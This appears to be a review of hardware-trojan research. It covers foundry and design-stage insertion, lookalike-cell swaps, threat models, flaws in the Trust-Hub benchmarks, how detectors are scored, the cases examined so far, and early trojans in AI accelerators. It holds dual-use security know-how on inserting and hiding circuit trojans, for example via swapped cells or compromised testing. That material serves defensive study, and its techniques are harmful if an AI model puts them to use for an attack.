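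Free space is the foundry attacker's main constraint. Trippel and colleagues explain that an attacker can't enlarge the chip without the owner noticing. Moving existing cells could disrupt the chip's timing and delay its delivery, which foundries usually promise in about three months. The attacker therefore needs existing gaps and a clear path from them to the targeted wire. Trippel and colleagues examined more than 60 layouts of three designs, many with defenses meant to remove that space. Some defenses did not work, and the effective ones still left tens to thousands of ways to fit known trojans. Perez and Pagliarini estimate that a designer would have to fill more than 95% of the chip, which is difficult in new manufacturing processes and can slow the chip down.

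### Cells that look the same

An attacker who replaces cells instead of adding them needs no free space. An owner who suspects the foundry can have a sample chip ground down from the back, photographed with a scanning electron microscope, and compared with the layout cell by cell. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) studied whether any swaps between cells of the same width from the same library would escape this inspection.

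Dorschel and colleagues used published images of chips from four manufacturing processes, with feature sizes from 90 to 28 nanometers. In every process, some cells had different functions but looked the same or almost the same. Most of these pairs were a gate and its inverse, which outputs 0 where the gate outputs 1. The 28-nanometer cell library had five pairs whose visible contacts matched exactly. The 90- and 40-nanometer libraries had one each, and the 65-nanometer library had only near matches. The researchers expect the problem to get worse in newer processes, but they had only one library for each size.

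They then altered layouts of a small RISC-V processor. Three swapped cells in the 65-nanometer version, or two in the 28-nanometer version, made the processor treat every program as fully privileged. They did not have the altered chips manufactured. Someone outside the foundry could make the same change by intercepting the layout file on its way there.

Because this trojan is always on, it would become obvious as soon as an ordinary program attempted a forbidden operation and succeeded, although no image of the kind they used would reveal it. It is not yet the stealthy and controllable replacement trojan that Trippel and colleagues had failed to find. Dorschel and colleagues say that adding a trigger would take many more swaps.

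The designer can remove the opportunity by not using the cells that have a lookalike. Leaving nine cell types out of the 28-nanometer design increased its area by only 0.013% and its power draw by only 0.022%. The attacker could still insert those cells, but they would no longer resemble any cell that belongs in the layout.

### Testing, packaging and assembly

Testing matters more for hiding or catching trojans than for inserting them. Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues (2025) conclude that trojans can enter a chip only before packaging, in *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, a white paper from the US standards agency NIST. They still call testing a security-critical stage, because a compromised tester could let infected chips into circulation.

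Even an always-on trojan with an obvious payload can reach customers if the tester skips the relevant test or reports a pass regardless of the result. For example, a single test of the access checks would expose the trojan in the processor with two swapped cells, so whoever controls that test decides whether the trojan ships. The risk is greatest where the foundry also does the testing. An owner can reduce it by having another company retest a small sample, since a trojan in the masks is in every chip made from them.

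A dishonest tester could also make a chip vulnerable without adding a gate. Sisejkovic and colleagues note that manufacturers often encrypt or destroy the interface to a chip's test circuitry after testing. If the tester left that interface working, an attacker who had the chip could read out secrets much as if the chip contained a leakage trojan.

Packaging offers an attacker slightly more opportunity. Sisejkovic and colleagues suggest that an assembly worker could add an antenna or even a malicious hardware block. An antenna does nothing unless a circuit on the chip receives its signal, so the attacker also needs help from an earlier phase. They describe such a conspiracy against an aircraft, in which an employee of the chip's owner reveals what the chip is for, an outside design house adds a trojan that halts the processor on a radio signal, the assembly company fits the antenna, and someone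 at the aircraft maker installs the chip in the right plane. They think such an attack might be more likely than one by a single party, since nobody has to do everything alone. But every extra participant could expose the plan, and their study contains no evidence for either view.

### Seven combinations of untrusted parties

Shakya and colleagues consider whether the defender trusts each of three parties: the vendor of bought-in blocks, the company that designs the chip, and the foundry. This gives 2³ = 8 combinations. Seven remain after excluding the one in which all three are trusted, since there is then nothing to defend against.

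| Model | Block vendor | Designer | Foundry | Typical case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Untrusted | Trusted | Trusted | A company builds bought-in blocks into its own chip |
| B | Trusted | Trusted | Untrusted | A company sends a sound design to an outside foundry |
| C | Trusted | Untrusted | Trusted | A rogue employee or corrupted design software |
| D | Untrusted | Untrusted | Untrusted | A customer buys finished chips off the shelf |
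| E | Untrusted | Untrusted | Trusted | Manufacture is sound but development isn't |
| F | Untrusted | Trusted | Untrusted | A company relies on outside blocks and an outside foundry |
| G | Trusted | Untrusted | Untrusted | A company owns its blocks but outsources design and manufacture |

One sentence in the paper describes model E as if only the foundry were untrusted, but that would be model B.

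The model determines what a defender can compare the chip with. In model B, the owner has a layout without trojans, and an inspector can compare images of the chip with it. In models A, C and E, the trojan is already in the layout and the foundry manufactures it faithfully, so the same comparison shows no difference. In model F, which Shakya and colleagues say applies to most trusted design houses, the owner can check whether the foundry followed the layout but has to check the bought-in blocks separately. A customer in model D has only the finished chip.

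Three parties are too few to cover the whole supply chain. Shakya and colleagues count design software as part of the designer and assembly as part of the foundry. Cell libraries are hard to place in this scheme because the supplier is typically the foundry or a company it has licensed. An untrusted foundry suggests model B, but a trojan in one of its cells could already be in the owner's layout, so comparing the chip with that layout would not reveal it.

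### Scores for effort and impact

In January 2023, Sisejkovic and colleagues tried to rank the entry points by giving each a score for effort (E) and impact (I):

E = κ / τ

I = τ · δ

Here κ is the difficulty of reverse engineering, which is 1 for RTL, 2 for a netlist, 3 for a layout and 5 for a finished device. The site term τ is 1 if the owner trusts the site and 2 otherwise. The access term δ is 2 if the attacker can alter the design directly and 1 if not, as with the vendor of a bought-in block.

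For an employee of an outside design house who works on the RTL, κ = 1, τ = 2 and δ = 2, which gives an effort of 0.5 and an impact of 4. A layout change at the foundry has κ = 3 and the same τ and δ, so its effort is 1.5 and its impact is still 4.

| Entry point | Effort | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Bought-in RTL block, at the owner's site | 1 | 1 |
| Owner's employee, RTL | 1 | 2 |
| Infected cell library, at the owner's site | 2 | 1 |
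| Outside design house, RTL | 0.5 | 4 |
| Outside design house, netlist | 1 | 4 |
| Foundry, layout | 1.5 | 4 |
| Foundry, doping | 2 | 4 |
| Assembly company, package | 2 | 2 |
| Distributor, swapped device | 2.5 | 2 |

Sisejkovic and colleagues conclude that outside design houses and foundries are the greatest threats, and that an outside design house with the RTL combines the lowest effort with the highest impact. The ranking is plausible, but the formulas can't support it, because they largely assume it. Labelling a site "untrusted" halves the effort and doubles the impact by definition. The ratio of impact to effort is

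I / E = τ²δ / κ

so the label alone multiplies the ratio by four. Going from a layout to readable code multiplies it only by three. If the owner decided to trust the design house, its scores would become 1 and 2, the same as for the owner's own employee, although nothing about the design or the people would have changed.

The label has some basis, because fewer of the owner's staff are watching an attacker at an outside site, which probably makes insertion easier. But that doesn't clearly justify doubling the impact. A trojan that halts a radar does the same damage whoever inserted it, and the impact formula has no term for the payload. The access score is also questionable. A bought-in block gets the lowest value because its vendor can't touch the rest of the chip, but that block may hold the key.

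The values of κ are ordinal, so they rank the levels without measuring the distances between them. An effort of 1.5 doesn't mean three times as much work as an effort of 0.5. The trial by Perez and Pagliarini suggests how uneven the distances are. Getting from the layout back to the netlist, one step on the scale, took 17 minutes on their chip. Working out what the gates in a netlist are for is also one step, but they could not estimate how long even a small part of it would take.

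### The foundry or the design stage

Rekhi and colleagues also consider a malicious designer more dangerous than a malicious manufacturer. Their scale gives a severity of 10 to a conspiracy of the designer, the manufacturer and the integrator, who joins the blocks. The severity falls to 8 without the manufacturer and to 6 without the designer. They state that these numbers only rank the threats.

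Their first reason is that designers know the circuit's internals and can choose a rare trigger. Their second is that manufacturers have to add hardware to the layout, which makes their trojans easier to detect. The second reason is weak. The trojans of Perez and Pagliarini fit this description, but A2 needs as little as one extra gate, and the swapped cells of Dorschel and colleagues add no hardware. Ghandali and colleagues describe a trojan that an attacker can insert by subtly altering existing transistors.

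Trippel and colleagues make the case for the foundry as a point of insertion. They cite an estimate that a leading-edge factory would cost $15–20 billion by 2020, so most companies have to let someone else make their chips. They also report that in 2005 the US government named the untrusted foundry as the most significant weakness in the microelectronics supply chain. These points show how many companies are exposed, but little about how easy the attack is. A better argument is that the foundry receives the layout after the owner has finished reviewing the code and checking the netlist, so a trojan added there avoids both checks.

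The dispute depends mostly on how much an outsider can learn from a layout. If reverse engineering is slow, designers have a large advantage. *REPQC* is evidence that software can do some of the reverse engineering, at least for one family of circuits, and Perez and Pagliarini cite a later framework that searches for security-relevant wires using only the layout. They chose AES, an easy target because its regular structure stands out, and they expect PRESENT to be harder to locate. None of these trials measured how long an outsider would need to understand an unfamiliar modern processor well enough to plant a targeted trojan in it. A trial that measured this would do more to settle the question than another scale.

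The owner can also inspect the finished chip for a foundry trojan, because the trojan makes the chip differ from the layout that the owner sent. The image comparison developed by Dorschel and colleagues found every trojan in an earlier public detection experiment. Their restriction on lookalike cells closes the gap they discovered, but not more exotic ones such as changes to doping. A design-stage trojan leaves the owner without a clean layout to compare against, and the attacker had readable code to work with. The design stage is therefore probably the greater danger for an owner who is willing to destroy some chips to inspect them under a microscope. Most owners don't do this, and for them a small trojan added at the foundry may be just as hard to find.

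## Which classes appear in competitions, benchmarks and surveys

Most published examples of hardware trojans enter at the design stage. Students and researchers made these examples, usually for a contest or to test a detection tool, so the counts depend heavily on the contest rules and on which trojans are easy to build. The counts are therefore weak evidence that the design stage is the greater danger.

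### The 2008 Embedded Systems Challenge

The first large set of trojans came from a 2008 student contest run by the Polytechnic Institute of New York University. Each team received the source code of an encryption device and an FPGA board to run it on. The device read plaintext from a keyboard and sent ciphertext to a video port. Teams had to add trojans that normal testing would not detect and that leaked the key, leaked the plaintext or denied service. An industry panel judged the entries on effectiveness and inventiveness.

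Some trojans activated on a single typed character, while others needed a sequence of characters, sometimes with particular timing. They most often leaked data through the device's ordinary ports. One trojan leaked the key as heat by drawing extra power for every 1, and another sent it by radio.

Karri and colleagues used the 38 contest entries, along with 18 trojans from earlier research, to test their five-attribute scheme. They report that user input triggered 59% of the contest entries, 34% were always on, 4% were time bombs and most of the rest responded to physical conditions. Half of the contest entries changed the device's function, 36% only leaked information and 14% denied service.

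These percentages can't describe 38 entries, because one time bomb in 38 would be 3% and two would be 5%, not the reported 4%. They fit a set of 56, so they probably cover the earlier trojans too. The article also seems to swap two of the effects, since its table has 28 trojans that leak information and 20 that change function. The text wrongly gives 37 of the 56 as the number of design-phase trojans with a user-input trigger. In the table, 37 is the total for the design phase, and only 22 of those have a user-input trigger.

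The table lists 38 trojans in RTL code and 18 at the transistor or physical level, which match the numbers of contest entries and earlier trojans respectively. The contestants were editing code, so the 38 are almost certainly theirs. If so, 28 entries leaked information, 8 denied service and 2 did something else, so most of the payloads were ones that the rules asked for. All 13 of the always-on entries leaked information, probably because a leak can leave the device's normal output unchanged.

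The rules and equipment probably influenced the triggers too. Some teams demonstrated their trojans to the judges, which is easier with a keyboard trigger than with a counter set for two years. The encryption device left little room on the FPGA for a large trigger. Nobody working on an FPGA board could thin a wire or change the doping of a transistor.

The contest shows that students can build user-triggered and always-on leaks when they have readable code, but not how often a real attacker would choose them. Karri and colleagues also list 12 classes without a known example, such as a time bomb that the foundry adds to the clock circuitry, and consider these just as important as the others.

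### The Trust-Hub collection

Trust-Hub has since become the standard source of examples. Shakya and colleagues built benchmarks for it, each an ordinary circuit with a trojan added by hand. Their 2017 count differs in several ways from Karri and colleagues' set.

| Class | Karri and colleagues, 2010 | Trust-Hub, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Specification phase | 1 | 0 |
| Design phase | 37 | 80 |
| Fabrication phase | 18 | 8 |
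| Testing or packaging phase | 0 | 0 |
| Always on | 18 | 11 |
| Triggered | 38 | 79 |
| Changes function | 20 | 35 |
| Leaks information | 28 | 24 |
| Denies service | 8 | 34 |
| Degrades performance | 0 | 3 |

The Trust-Hub figures add up to 88 by phase, 90 by activation and 96 by effect, while the text of the paper gives a total of 91. The effect figures may add up to more than 91 because some trojans have more than one effect. The other differences have no obvious explanation, so the shares are approximate.

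The collection has grown only slightly since. Krieg (2023), in *Reflections on Trusting TrustHUB*, counted 106 benchmarks, apparently the latest full count. Of these, 59 are RTL code, 39 are netlists and 8 are layouts. Half of the benchmarks (53) use one of two kinds of host, the AES encryption circuit or a serial port called RS232.

Trojans in code and netlists are probably more common largely because they are easier to make and share. Anyone with free software can write an RTL trojan, copy it into another circuit and share the result. A realistic layout requires a foundry's cell library, which usually comes with a confidentiality agreement. *TrojanLoC* used a library made for teaching because using a foundry's own library might have breached such an agreement. Fabricating a chip also costs money and takes months.

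The collection also has no category for privilege escalation, which would be hard to include because the collection's two microcontrollers, the 8051 and the PIC16F84, have no separate administrator mode that a trojan could unlock. None of the documented hosts is an AI accelerator.

The host circuits are also small, as Shakya and colleagues acknowledge, which can make a trojan unrealistically conspicuous. One benchmark adds 731 cells to a circuit of 6,473, an increase of 11%, whereas the trojans in the Illinois Malicious Processors added less than 0.1%.

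Literature surveys offer little independent evidence about which classes matter, because they review the same published designs and the same people tend to write them. Karri and Tehranipoor, who helped create the five-attribute scheme, co-wrote the 2016 survey *Hardware Trojans: Lessons Learned after One Decade of Research*. Tehranipoor and two of their co-authors also worked on the Trust-Hub benchmarks. Shakya and colleagues took their seven combinations of untrusted parties from this survey. These overlaps make agreement between the survey, the scheme and the benchmarks unsurprising.

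### Benchmarks that don't work as labeled

Many researchers rely on Trust-Hub's trojan benchmarks. Trust-Hub (2023) reported about 36 downloads a day between July 2020 and March 2023 and listed trojan benchmarks first among its top categories. But Krieg found that most of the benchmarks have serious flaws. He examined 83 of them and found only three in which the trojan works as specified, does harm, stays hidden and survives synthesis.

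His main example is AES-T800, which is supposed to leak part of an encryption key after four particular plaintexts arrive in order. This works when the RTL code is simulated. After synthesis, however, the trigger fires as soon as the circuit comes out of reset, because synthesis software interprets the code differently from simulation software. The trojan is labelled as externally triggered, but the resulting hardware is effectively always on, so catching it in the netlist would not show that a test can detect externally triggered trojans.

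Other triggers may never fire. Krieg tried to activate triggers in the netlist benchmarks with a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a logical condition, and failed for almost all of them. He also could not confirm that eleven serial-port trojans work. These include RS232-T1200 and RS232-T1700, so their published probabilities may belong to triggers that can't fire. Shakya and colleagues describe a check meant to prevent this problem. Either some benchmarks never went through it, or Krieg's method missed the inputs that would activate their triggers.

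Krieg's standard is strict, and "three out of 83" makes the collection sound worse than it is. A trojan can be marked down for stealth because it adds a file to the design or mixes tabs and spaces. A buyer reading the code might notice these signs, but they don't affect a tool that analyzes the netlist. Nine serial-port trojans fail only because the original serial port can't send data, a fault unrelated to the trojans. Triggers that can't fire are a more serious problem, because any test that waits for one to fire will fail.

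Krieg left out the eight layout benchmarks, which change physical properties such as the width of a wire, because they have no clean version for comparison and he knew of no work that used them. A search of a large engineering library also found no experiments on one of the two host circuits. The collection contains a few degradation trojans, but hardly anyone seems to test detectors on them.

### Trojans written by software

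Software can produce far more example trojans than people can make by hand, but not necessarily more kinds. Early tools chose wires that rarely take a certain value and attached a ready-made trojan to them. *Automatic Hardware Trojan Insertion using Machine Learning* (Cruz, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2022) objects that this method considers only how rarely the wires take that value. Two trojans can have the same chance of firing and still differ in other ways, such as how hard it is to set their wires deliberately.

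Their own tool, MIMIC, describes each wire by 14 properties, including how often it changes and how far it is from the circuit's inputs. It learns which properties are typical of known trojans, finds similar wires in a new circuit and checks that the resulting trigger can fire. It produces more varied trojans than the earlier tools. But MIMIC is designed to imitate the examples it learns from, so it probably won't produce classes that are missing from them.

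Language models have made it much easier to generate trojans in RTL, because RTL is ordinary text. *TrojanLoC* used GPT-4.1 to generate more than 17,000 infected designs from about 4,000 clean ones. The trojans are evenly divided among the paper's four payload types because the model was instructed to produce one trojan of each type per design, so the split does not show which types an attacker would prefer. The dataset has no separate category for privilege escalation and does not classify the trojans by trigger.

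A prompt can also exclude a class of trigger. For *Translating Common Security Assertions Across Processor Designs* (2025), researchers gave ChatGPT-4 the code of modules from a RISC-V processor and asked for trojans that fire on specific signals, which ruled out always-on trojans. One suggested target was the module that controls which memory a program may use. A trojan there could allow privilege escalation, so this approach can produce a class of trojan that Trust-Hub lacks.

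More recent work improves the trojans without widening their range. *CITADEL* (October 2026) starts with a public catalog of known hardware weaknesses. A user chooses a weakness and a place in the design, and a language model writes the trojan. All the generated trojans had valid syntax, stayed hidden in large random simulations and fired under the intended conditions. Krieg could not confirm all three properties for most of Trust-Hub. *TrojanGYM* (2026) adds a detector so that the language model can adapt its trojans to it. Both still work in RTL.

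A few projects insert trojans below RTL. *LATENT* (2025) uses a language model to choose components and locations for trojans in analog circuits, and *An Automated Framework for Generating Stealthy Cell-Embedded Hardware Trojans* hides them inside standard cells. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* (2025) describes a contest between trojan insertion and defenses built into the layout. These projects show that RTL dominates because it is convenient, and that trojans can also be built at lower levels.

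*Demystifying Gate-Level Localization of RTL Trojans* (2026) reports that a 2025 detection contest at ICCAD, a conference on chip design software, still took eight of its ten trojan types from Trust-Hub. The other two came from industrial designs. The final test used 60 netlists, 40 of which contained a trojan. All ten types began as RTL code, so the contest did not test detection of trojans that a foundry adds to the layout.

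### What a detector's score covers

Detection tools usually try to identify the gates that belong to a trojan. Recall is the share of trojan gates that the tool finds, and precision is the share of flagged gates that belong to a trojan. A tool with high recall can still perform poorly if its precision is low. *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* recalculates the results of an early detector with a reported recall of 82.6% on Trust-Hub circuits. Its precision was only about 5%, because it also flagged roughly half of all normal gates.

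Many papers therefore report F1, which is high only if both precision P and recall R are high:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 can still mislead if the test circuits resemble the training circuits. Trust-Hub circuits often resemble each other because the collection adds different trojans to the same host. *Protocol effects on feature-based hardware-Trojan detection across Trust-Hub families* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured the size of this effect. The study used 16 netlists based on five hosts, with 49,124 gates in total, and trained the same detectors while changing only which gates were held back for testing.

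| Gates held back for testing | F1, random forest | F1, XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| A random tenth of all gates at a time | 0.914 | 0.946 |
| One whole netlist at a time | 0.636 | 0.732 |
| All versions of one host at a time | 0.460 | 0.464 |

Random forest and XGBoost are common machine-learning methods that combine many decision trees. In the first test, the detector had been trained on most of each circuit. In the second, it had usually been trained on the same host circuit with a different trojan. Only the third test used a host circuit absent from the training data. The random forest found 39% of the trojan gates on average in that test, compared with 85% in the first.

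Four of the hosts had more than one version, and all but two of their 46,628 normal gates shared a name with a gate in another version. A detector can do well on such data partly by recognizing the normal circuit, which would not help an engineer with a new design.

Five hosts are too few to predict the size of the drop elsewhere, and Xiao and colleagues do not try to. The detectors found at least 92% of the trojan gates on one unfamiliar host but at most 20% on another. However, the scores of both tree-based methods fell for all five hosts, and changing the random seeds and the sets of features did not reverse this result.

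False alarms would also be a problem on a large chip. On an unfamiliar host, the random forest wrongly flagged 0.31% of normal gates. At that rate, a million-gate design would produce about 3,100 false alarms, and the detector would still miss most of the trojan gates.

The scores on newer datasets need the same scrutiny. *TrojanLoC* reports an F1 of 0.99 for deciding whether a design contains a trojan. Each clean design has four infected versions, and the paper says only that 80% of the data went to training and 20% to testing. If versions of the same design ended up in both sets, the score could be inflated in the way Xiao and colleagues describe.

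About 80% of the *TrojanLoC* dataset is infected, so a program that always answered "trojan" would be right about 80% of the time. An older detector, TrojanSAINT, had the same accuracy on the designs it could process. GPT-4o reached 94% when it was given the code and asked whether it contained a trojan, even though the researchers had removed comments and names that gave the trojans away. That suggests that many of the trojans GPT-4.1 wrote are fairly easy to recognize, and an attacker would presumably take more care to hide one.

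Even a perfect result on a small collection leaves a detector's true miss rate very uncertain. Suppose a detector found the trojan in all 16 of Xiao and colleagues' netlists. If these were independent, random examples of all trojans, its true miss rate would be below about 17%, with 95% confidence, because 0.83¹⁶ is about 0.05. If the versions of one host count as a single example, there are only five examples, and the miss rate could be as high as 45%. Neither figure would apply to a real attacker, who doesn't pick trojans at random and can test them against published detectors first.

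A paper that claims its tool detects "hardware trojans" based on Trust-Hub results has therefore usually shown only that the tool can find digital trojans in the code or netlists of small, well-known circuits. That is useful for checking a purchased block that resembles those circuits. The results don't show that the tool would detect an A2-type analog trigger, altered doping or a swapped cell, and it would miss any of these that the foundry introduced after the netlist was finished.

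## What has been observed in chips in use

Nobody has publicly confirmed a hardware trojan in a chip that customers were using. Sisejkovic and colleagues knew of no such case in January 2023, and none appears to have come to light by December 2026. SEMI, the chip industry's trade association, calls trojans a tangible threat rather than a theoretical one, but this does not show that anyone has carried out such an attack. When North Dakota State University announced the discovery of a new type of trojan in May 2026, it still presented secretly compromised chips as a "what if" (NDSU, 2026).

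In October 2026, thieves took about $102 million in cryptocurrency from some 315 accounts linked to Ledger wallets, small devices that store the keys to such accounts. Zetter (2026), in *Who Is Planting Backdoors in Ledger Crypto Wallets?*, reports that the wallets came from an authorized reseller based in Malaysia and contained hidden implants. Nobody has reported that the attackers altered a chip's circuitry, so the added parts were implants and not trojans.

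A few older cases come closer to a trojan, though each lacks some piece of evidence.

### The Syrian radar

On September 6, 2007, Israeli aircraft bombed a suspected nuclear reactor in Syria, and Syrian air defenses did not stop them. Israel officially took responsibility in 2018. According to CCDCOE's *Operation Orchard/Outside the Box (2007)*, a summary by a NATO-affiliated cyber defense center, the aircraft attacked a radar site near the Turkish border, first electronically and then with a guided missile. The Syrian radar network stayed down for the whole raid.

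The trojan theory spread through blogs. Adee (2008), in *The Hunt for the Kill Switch*, describes posts speculating that the radar's commercial processors had a hidden backdoor and that someone had blocked the radar by sending them a code. Markoff (2009), in *Old Trick Threatens the Newest Weapons*, cites an anonymous American semiconductor executive who claimed direct knowledge of the operation and said Americans had supplied Israel with the technology for disabling the radars. Markoff could not verify this. Military and industry officials had told Fulghum, Wall and Butler (2007) that the United States gave some advice beforehand but no direct help. Even if the executive was right, the technology could have disabled the radars from outside, without a trojan in their chips.

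A network attack would explain the failure without any altered chip. ABC News' *Israel used electronic attack in air strike against Syrian mystery target* (2007) cites American industry and retired military officials who thought Israel had used something like Suter, a US system that beams data into an enemy's air defense network. Its operators can view the enemy's sensor data, insert false targets and take over as the network's administrator. The missile is also slight evidence against a trojan, since an attacker who can switch off a radar remotely has less need to destroy it.

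If the bloggers were right, the trojan had an external trigger and a denial-of-service payload. But nobody seems to have published an examination of the radar's processors, so the theory rests on speculation and anonymous claims.

### The hidden access in the ProASIC3

The physical evidence is much better for the ProASIC3, an FPGA used in military and industrial equipment. eeNews Europe dates its design to 2002 and its launch by the American company Actel to 2005. Microsemi later took over Actel. Customers load their own circuit design into the chip, and the documentation stated that nobody could read that design back out.

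Skorobogatov and Woods (2012), in *Breakthrough silicon scanning discovers backdoor in military chip*, looked for undocumented functions in a military chip by sending commands to its JTAG port, a standard test connection. They tried different combinations of command codes and compared the chip's power draw to tell which codes did different things. One undocumented function required a 128-bit key. The correct key unlocked many other functions, including one that reads out the customer's design.

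The chip protected this key well against ordinary power analysis. Skorobogatov and Woods estimate that an attacker using that method would have to guess 32 bits correctly before seeing any difference in the measurements. At 15 seconds per guess, trying all 2³² possibilities would take about 2,000 years. With their own, more sensitive method, they extracted the key in about a day.

*Backdoor Found (Maybe) in Chinese-Made Military Silicon Chips* (Schneier, 2012) reprints the argument that followed. Microsemi said that the key gave access to an internal facility for factory testing and failure analysis, which it disabled in all shipped chips. Once a customer had programmed a chip, the facility would open only with that customer's passcode. The researchers replied that the passcode protected the facility only if the customer also set a special fuse, which Microsemi did not tell customers about.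 They added that the same key worked in every chip of four product families, and that their method could extract the passcode too. Computerwoche reports that Microsemi could not confirm the extraction because it did not have the researchers' equipment.

Some early coverage blamed China for the backdoor. Skorobogatov, in *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research*, denies ever saying so, and the claim isn't in the paper either. But he had earlier written to government officials about an American chip "manufactured in China" with a backdoor "inserted by the manufacturer", which made the misreading easy. An outside researcher whom Schneier quotes thought it highly improbable that a factory had added such a complex function, and easier for one to flip a single bit and reactivate something the designers had meant to turn off.

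Skorobogatov also reports that Microsemi later reviewed the findings with him and confirmed that the access was the factory test interface. If someone added this access to harm customers, it was an externally triggered trojan inserted in the design phase, with leakage as its main payload. An attacker could also use it to reprogram the chip or damage it permanently.

### China's questions about the H20

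The H20 is a data-center GPU that Nvidia made less powerful than its best chips to meet US export rules for China. On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, announced that it had summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the chip. The agency gave no technical evidence in its statement. It mentioned calls by US lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips, and said American AI experts had described Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely as mature.

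Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. David Reber, the company's chief security officer, wrote in a blog post on August 5 that its GPUs have no kill switches and should not have any, because hackers could exploit them.

Only the questions and the denial are documented. A hidden remote shutdown would be an externally triggered denial-of-service trojan, and hidden tracking would be a leakage trojan that reveals the chip's location. Either function could also be in firmware, and then it would not be a hardware trojan. A tracking function that US law openly required would not be one either, because it would not be hidden.

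Neither statement is strong evidence. A company that had built in a secret shutdown would deny it, and a regulator in a trade dispute might voice suspicions it can't support. Independent engineers would need access to the design and to finished chips to settle the matter, and Nvidia would be reluctant to give a foreign government either.

### Why intent is hard to prove

A trojan is deliberate by definition, but an engineer who examines a circuit learns what it can do, not why somebody built it.

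Skorobogatov and Woods claim that traces of the ProASIC3 backdoor in Actel's design software prove it was deliberate. The traces are good evidence against an oversight but not evidence of malice, because engineers also build test interfaces deliberately. Anyone could download the software for free, which makes it an odd place to leave traces of a secret backdoor. The strong protection of the key fits both explanations, since a maker would want to keep outsiders from using either a test interface or a backdoor.

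They also offer a criterion that doesn't depend on intent. An undocumented command is a backdoor if it gives access to customer data that should be inaccessible, and a debug feature if it leaves the chip's security intact. Customers may find this more useful than a definition based on intent, because a thief who has the key can steal the design regardless of what Actel's engineers intended. But the criterion can't distinguish a trojan from a badly secured test port.

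Spectre and Meltdown are vulnerabilities in the way processors save time by running instructions before it is clear whether they are needed. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Backdoors*, Maarten Bron of the security company Riscure says that one could call these vulnerabilities unforeseen consequences of old design choices, while others may insist that they are backdoors.

Whether a hidden function counts as a trojan can also depend on who owns the chip. An American defense contractor told Adee that a European chip maker had built a remote kill switch into processors for French military equipment, so that France could disable the equipment if an enemy captured it. Adee could not confirm the story. If it is true, the switch is a safeguard for France, but an export customer who didn't know about it would have good reason to call it a trojan.

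Malicious intent should be easier to prove for a trojan inserted at the foundry, because working gates that are missing from the owner's layout are hard to explain innocently. A designer who added a circuit during the design phase can say that it was meant for testing, and investigators would then need documents or witnesses. Skorobogatov and Woods note that someone examining a finished chip would not know who had inserted an undocumented feature, or at what stage.

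Markoff recalls press reports from the 1980s that the US National Security Agency had a hardware back door in encryption machines made by the Swiss company Crypto AG. In 2020, the Washington Post confirmed the core of the story from a classified CIA history, which described how the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly owned the company and rigged its products. This is arguably the best-documented case similar to a hardware trojan, but the weakness was largely in the encryption methods that the company itself chose, so it does not count as a confirmed change to a chip's circuitry.

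### Why there are no confirmed cases

The simplest explanation is that trojans are rare because attackers have easier options. Someone who can break in through software doesn't need to corrupt a chip years in advance and hope that it reaches the right target. If so, attackers who do turn to hardware should prefer the easiest kind of tampering, and the Ledger thefts fit this. But those thefts are weak evidence about governments, which may want access that lasts for years or works on machines with no network connection. A trojan would be most worth the effort against such targets, and their owners are also the least likely to disclose one.

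Another possibility is that trojans exist but nobody has found them. Beaumont and colleagues considered it likely that many would never be detected. Cursor's *Kill switches*, an article in the magazine of Eindhoven University of Technology, reports that experts hesitate to estimate how many kill switches there are. If so, wider and better inspection would eventually turn some up. This possibility is hard to test at present because owners rarely take chips apart and ordinary tests miss well-hidden trojans.

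Companies or governments may also have found trojans and kept quiet. Sisejkovic and colleagues doubt that a company would announce an infected chip, since the news could damage its business. A chip maker can't patch silicon, so an announcement might also commit it to replacing every affected chip. The wallet makers' behavior makes such silence plausible. The hardware hacker Joe Grand told Ledger about implants in March 2026, months before the thefts. In October, an executive at Ledger's competitor Trezor wrote that there was no evidence of compromised Trezor devices. But Grand says he had found implants in two of them and told the company in August, according to Zetter's *Trezor Wallets Also Compromised with Implants* (2026).

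If secrecy is the reason, one would expect vague official hints and occasional leaks, and there have been some. Markoff cites a White House review that mentioned several "unambiguous, deliberate subversions" of computer hardware, but Melissa Hathaway, who wrote the review, declined to give specifics. The phrase could refer to counterfeits or implants. A former federal prosecutor told Markoff that in the early 1980s, US agencies altered the hardware of a computer bound for Russia so that it would work erratically and could be disabled remotely. It is unclear whether they altered any chips.

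Secrecy is less convincing as a complete explanation, because everyone who found a trojan would have to be a company or agency with a reason to stay silent. Academic researchers also take chips apart, and the first confirmed trojan would make its discoverer famous. Skorobogatov and Woods were quick to present their backdoor as the first documented case of its kind.

A simple formula shows why the lack of cases can't decide between these explanations. Suppose that *N* chip designs in use contain a trojan. Let *d* be the chance that somebody finds a given trojan, and *r* the chance that the finder then publishes it with convincing proof of intent. If the cases are independent, then:

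P(no confirmed case) = (1 − d × r)ᴺ

The result is close to 1 if *N*, *d* or *r* is small enough, that is, if trojans are rare, undetected or undisclosed. The ProASIC3 case shows that *r* can also be low when a finder publishes everything but can't prove intent.

If *d* and *r* were both 10%, ten infected designs would produce no confirmed case 90% of the time, and a hundred would produce none 37% of the time. If both were 50%, ten infected designs would produce none only about 6% of the time. The lack of confirmed cases would therefore be good evidence that trojans are rare if inspection were common and its results were public. Nobody has published figures from which to estimate *d* or *r*, so the lack of confirmed cases is compatible with there being no infected designs or a hundred.

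## Experiments on AI accelerators

The evidence on trojans in AI accelerators comes from experiments in which researchers designed the trojan themselves. Most of it comes from four experiments published between October 2025 and November 2026. In two of them, the trojan is split between the chip and the weights of the neural network that runs on it.

### Experiments before 2025

Each neuron in a neural network computes one number, its activation, from earlier activations. In 2018, Clements and Lao described a trojan that makes a network give a wrong answer for one particular input. Amgain, Lobo and colleagues explain in *HAMLOCK* (2025) that the trojan's circuit monitors a small share of the neurons, such as 0.03%, and fires when their activations match the pattern that the chosen input produces. In the grid, this trojan has an external trigger and a degradation payload.

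Another early design compares 72 bits of an image with a stored value. As with other circuits of this kind, matching a larger pattern would take proportionally more hardware.

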